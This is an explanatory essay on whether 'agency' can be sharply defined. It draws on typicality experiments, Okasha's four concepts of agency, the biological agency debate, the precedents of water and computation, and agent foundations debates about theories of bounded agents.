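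People's sense that some things are better examples than others isn't a reliable guide to whether a category has sharp edges either. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate how good various odd numbers were as examples of an odd number, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The number 3 got an average rating of 1.6, and 447 got 3.7. In a further experiment, everyone first agreed that being odd isn't a matter of degree, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

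Most people would say that a cat is a better example of an agent than a slime mould. They would probably say the same if agency had an exact definition and both met it. These judgements may reflect how familiar a thing is or how quickly it comes to mind. So they can't show that agency has fuzzy edges, and the schemes that grade agency need other support.

This applies to experts too. Cole Wyeth, who wrote *We are confused about agency*, calls agents "an empirical cluster" whose members share properties such as learning and planning. A commenter asked him to classify twenty candidates. Wyeth gave a plain yes to eleven, including a nematode worm, a dog, the company Amazon and a rocket that steers itself. He said no to evolution by natural selection, and yes to a humanoid robot only if its software was any good. He hedged about the other seven, which included a thermostat and the United Kingdom.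 This mix of clear and uncertain cases fits a cluster, but someone who hadn't yet learned the definition of a prime number might sort numbers in much the same way.

### Four meanings of "agent"

Some disagreements about agency may be about what the word means. In 2023, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha separated four concepts that writers use it for. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, explains that Okasha starts with the two extremes. One requires only that the force behind an action come from inside the system, while the other requires the action to express a prior intention.

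| Concept | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The immediate cause of what it does is internal | A beating heart | A species that dies out |
| Intelligent | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response | A thermostat | A clock |
| Rational | Its choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function | A bird that ranks possible mates consistently | A person whose preferences go in a circle |
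| Intentional | It acts because of beliefs, desires and intentions | A person who goes out to buy bread | A bacterium that swims toward oxygen |

These concepts don't form a simple scale from weak to strong. A person whose preferences go in a circle still acts on beliefs and desires, so he is an intentional agent but not a rational one. A bird might be a rational agent without being an intentional one.

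Okasha also distinguishes two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some writers think that organisms really are agents, and that this makes them different from organs or ecosystems. Others find it helpful to treat organisms as if they were agents when explaining how their behaviour evolved. For example, biologists may say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she "knows" it won't survive, without supposing that she has thought about it. If chemists built an organism from scratch, the first reason could apply to it, but the second would not, because its behaviour would have no evolutionary history to explain. Bourrat and Barron similarly distinguish having goals from being easier to explain in terms of goals.

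None of the four concepts fully supports the first claim. The "intelligent" concept comes closest, but single cells in a body and the immune system also meet it, so it doesn't pick out what is special about organisms. Okasha thinks autonomy is what's missing.

*Generative models of living development*, a proposal for research on artificial life, distinguishes three senses of "agency". The first is the coordination of sensing and action, the second is an organisation that adds self-maintenance and norms, and the third is "genuine" agency, which requires a first-person perspective. A biologist who calls bacteria agents and a critic who disagrees because bacteria aren't conscious may therefore agree about everything bacteria do.

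All this favours the view that several concepts share the word "agency", but doesn't prove it. Colour, weight and resistance to acid were different tests for gold, and they turned out to identify the same thing. To show that agency is like jade, one would have to find that Okasha's concepts have different explanations and that knowing whether a system meets one of them does little to help predict whether it meets the others.

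### A concept without a research programme

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly argue in *Biological agency* (2025) that biology gains nothing from the concept of agency. They criticise the claim that all organisms, even those without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They say there is no evidence that this idea can advance experimental research, and that feedback mechanisms evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

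One of their objections is that explanations in terms of goals can be circular. If the only evidence that a hare has the goal of escaping is that it escapes, the goal can't explain the escape. To explain it, the goal has to be linked to something else we can detect, and they doubt this is possible without appealing to natural selection. DiFrisco says in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that the word "agency" also brings in ideas from human life, such as deliberation and personhood, that don't apply to simple organisms.

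*The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (2024) makes the complaint more bluntly, saying that an influential paper on purpose merely redescribes *norms of reaction*, the evolved rules by which an organism develops differently in different conditions. A plant that grows broad leaves in shade and narrow ones in sun has a norm of reaction, and botanists have long studied such plants without calling them agents. Okasha similarly told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for this kind of flexibility.

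The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says they have misunderstood it. With Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, she defined agency in 2022 as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence and functioning by regulating itself in response to its conditions. This definition doesn't mention desires or intentions, and Sultan thinks the claim that agency is widespread can be tested. The three argue that agency helps to explain what gene-focused accounts leave out, including how organisms develop, what they inherit besides genes, and where new traits come from.

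A change of diet illustrates their point. Suppose some animals start eating a new plant. No gene makes them try it, but their offspring now grow up where the plant is an important food, so selection favours those that digest it well. The animals' behaviour has changed the course of their evolution. Biologists already call this "behavioural drive", and DiFrisco can accept the whole account. For him, an organism's "decision" is a convenient name for a mechanism, which can respond to the organism's circumstances.

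Walsh goes further than Sultan's reply requires. Buskell and Currie (2017), in *Forces, friction and fractionation*, say he thinks biology should fundamentally be about organisms, and that organisms are fundamentally purposive. He distinguishes object theories, which explain movement by laws external to the system, from agent theories, which explain it by the system's pursuit of its own purposes. Ball illustrates the difference by imagining a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's path, but Ball says we have to assume the pigeon doesn't want to plummet even to predict that it won't.

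The pigeon example isn't a strong argument for a general theory of agency, though. Anyone who has watched pigeons can predict that this one will fly, and a physiologist could explain the reflex that opens its wings. A theory of agency would need to add something that applies to both pigeons and bacteria and that neither pigeon-watchers nor physiologists could have told us.

In his reply to DiFrisco and Gawne, Ball says they have mistaken agency, a phenomenon, for a rival theory. Photosynthesis is the name for what molecules do together when they absorb light and pass on electrons, not an alternative to explaining how they do it. Agency could likewise be the name for what an organism's mechanisms do together. He also denies that natural selection makes further explanation unnecessary. Selection is the reason animals have eyes, but we need optics and neuroscience to explain how they see. Similarly,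 selection may have given foxes a tendency to chase hares, but we can't predict from that whether a tired fox with cubs to guard will chase a particular hare.

His point about selection is convincing and answers the claim that goal-directedness is just adaptation. The comparison with photosynthesis is weaker. Biologists can say which organisms photosynthesise and trace the steps involved, so they know that the word names one process, with variants. The two sides disagree about whether "agency" names one process.

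Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets two requirements for an account of agency. It should locate agency among the causes of what organisms do, and it should show that their behaviour can't be explained without agency. The mechanisms of chemotaxis arguably meet the first requirement for a bacterium. The second is harder to meet, because whenever a biologist discovers the mechanism behind a behaviour, a critic can ask what is left for agency to explain.

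An experiment could give an answer. Suppose researchers ranked fifty species by how well they get round obstacles, and this ranking was a better predictor of how well the same species handle conflicting signals than the size of their nervous systems or anything else biologists already measure. The concept of agency would then help predict behavior in a way that existing measures don't. Henry Potter, who developed the eight criteria for organisms as causes with Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta Magazine that finding ways to measure different dimensions of agency would be the main route to making it a scientific concept. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, also want to judge talk of goals by whether it is testable and leads to new discoveries, rather than by what words traditionally mean. By that standard DiFrisco and Gawne have a good case at present, but later results could overturn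 it.

### Water, life and computation

Perhaps it is too early to define agency. In 2002, the philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba argued that it was too early to define life. Before modern chemistry, people could describe water only by properties such as being wet, transparent and good at dissolving things. Some other liquids share these properties, and alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". People could not have learned that water is H₂O by thinking about the word "water". They needed a theory of molecules, which also explained why ice and steam are water even though they aren't wet and clear in the same way.

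Cleland and Chyba think definitions of life fail for the same reason. A definition that requires reproduction excludes mules, and one that requires only taking in fuel and growing includes fire. Biologists need a general theory of living systems before they can define life better. Such a theory is hard to develop because all known life has a common ancestor, so nobody can tell which shared features are essential and which are accidents of that ancestor's history. Researchers on agency have a similar problem, since the cases that don't share this ancestry, such as robots, are the ones people argue about.

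If this is the right precedent, researchers should study good examples of agency before trying to define it. They should also expect to be surprised by some borderline cases, as people must once have been surprised to learn that steam is water.

Computation is a more encouraging precedent. Mathematicians long had only an informal idea of what it meant to calculate something by following rules. In 1936 Alan Turing imagined a clerk working with pencil and paper who can distinguish a limited number of symbols, looks at a few at a time, and follows a finite list of rules. He described a simple machine that could do anything the clerk could, and proposed that a function is computable if some machine of this kind can calculate it.

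Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel had each already proposed a definition of computability that looked completely different from Turing's. Mathematicians soon proved that all three definitions cover exactly the same functions. Nobody can prove that they match the informal idea of computability, because it was never exact, but nearly everyone accepts that they do. The category also has a sharp edge. For example, no machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

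Definitions of agency haven't converged like this. Barzegar and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent, but Kenton and colleagues don't. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium swimming toward food as the clearest example of an agent, but it arguably fails Kenton and colleagues' test. These definitions may be early attempts that better ones will replace, or there may be no single thing for them to converge on.

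### Altair's bet and his critics

In *Agent foundations*, Altair says that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so it can be studied mathematically. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out the theory of computation, a century before electronic computers, if they had badly needed it. Chemists, by contrast, needed many experiments because everyday observation couldn't tell them what matter was made of. Altair thinks that decades of living among agents and intensive discussion with other researchers have already given him enough information, and that the task is to understand it.

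One long reply to Altair's post accuses him of overlooking a selection effect. It argues that the theory of computation is famous because it turned out so well, but many other ideas that seem clear have never had a neat formal definition, and computation may be close to unique. The same critic asks why Altair doesn't test his ideas on humans, who are available and at least sometimes behave like agents. Altair answers that he constantly checks whether his assumptions fit reality, but that after more than three years of work he doesn't yet have a theory to test. Another commenter defends him, noting that most experiments also lead nowhere and that thought experiments gave physics some of its most basic concepts.

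A third possibility is that agency resembles the subjects of complex systems research, where observation has to come first. Biologists noticed that the energy an animal uses rises roughly as its mass to the power ¾, so that an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Theorists later derived this from the way bodies distribute resources through branching networks, but probably nobody would have thought of the derivation without having seen the pattern.

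Commenters also questioned Altair's claim that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Turing was trying to solve a problem in logic, whether a general method could decide if any given mathematical statement is provable. Altair replied that his version was still his impression, though he wasn't very confident of it. The commenters' version weakens his comparison, because it means Turing knew exactly what his definition had to do. To prove that no such method existed, he had to define what a method was. Perhaps the closest thing in the study of agency is the agent structure problem, but "agent-like structure" itself needs defining.

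### Whether limited agents have a clean theory

Wyeth and Richard Ngo, another writer on agent foundations, disagree about what such a theory could look like. Both accept that expected utility theory is a neat account of something. Wyeth thinks it works well for ideal agents but doesn't expect a clean theory of *bounded* agents, which have limited memory and time. Ngo thinks the failures of expected utility theory are signs of a better, undiscovered theory, as problems in the physics of space and time were before Einstein.

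Limits on thinking are hard to fit into a neat theory. A chess player with five minutes left must decide how long to think about her next move. Calculating the best amount of time would use some of the five minutes, and so would deciding how long to spend on that calculation. In practice she relies on habits that suit chess and might be useless in poker.

Wyeth's post likens agency to life. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, he says that different theories may suit different aspects of agency while sharing some general principles and limits. A commenter replies that a biologist in 1800 could have been just as satisfied with Linnaeus's system for classifying species, without knowing that Darwin's theory was missing.

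Another commenter argues by analogy with physics. Just as Einstein's mechanics turns into Newton's at low speeds, a full theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as $b\to\infty$, where $b$ is the limit on an agent's memory and computing time. Wyeth accepts this but points out that this only describes what a clean theory would be like if there were one. He is right, because many messy collections of rules would also approach the ideal as the limits disappeared. We can therefore infer little about bounded agents from the neatness of the ideal case.

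Neither of them has much direct evidence. Wyeth relies partly on intuitions from theoretical computer science and is only about 65% confident in his claim that "confused" is the wrong word for the state of the field. Ngo used to criticise what he called "rationality realism", roughly the view that rationality has a simple and powerful theory. In the discussion of Altair's post, he says he has changed his mind dramatically and now holds a view very close to it.
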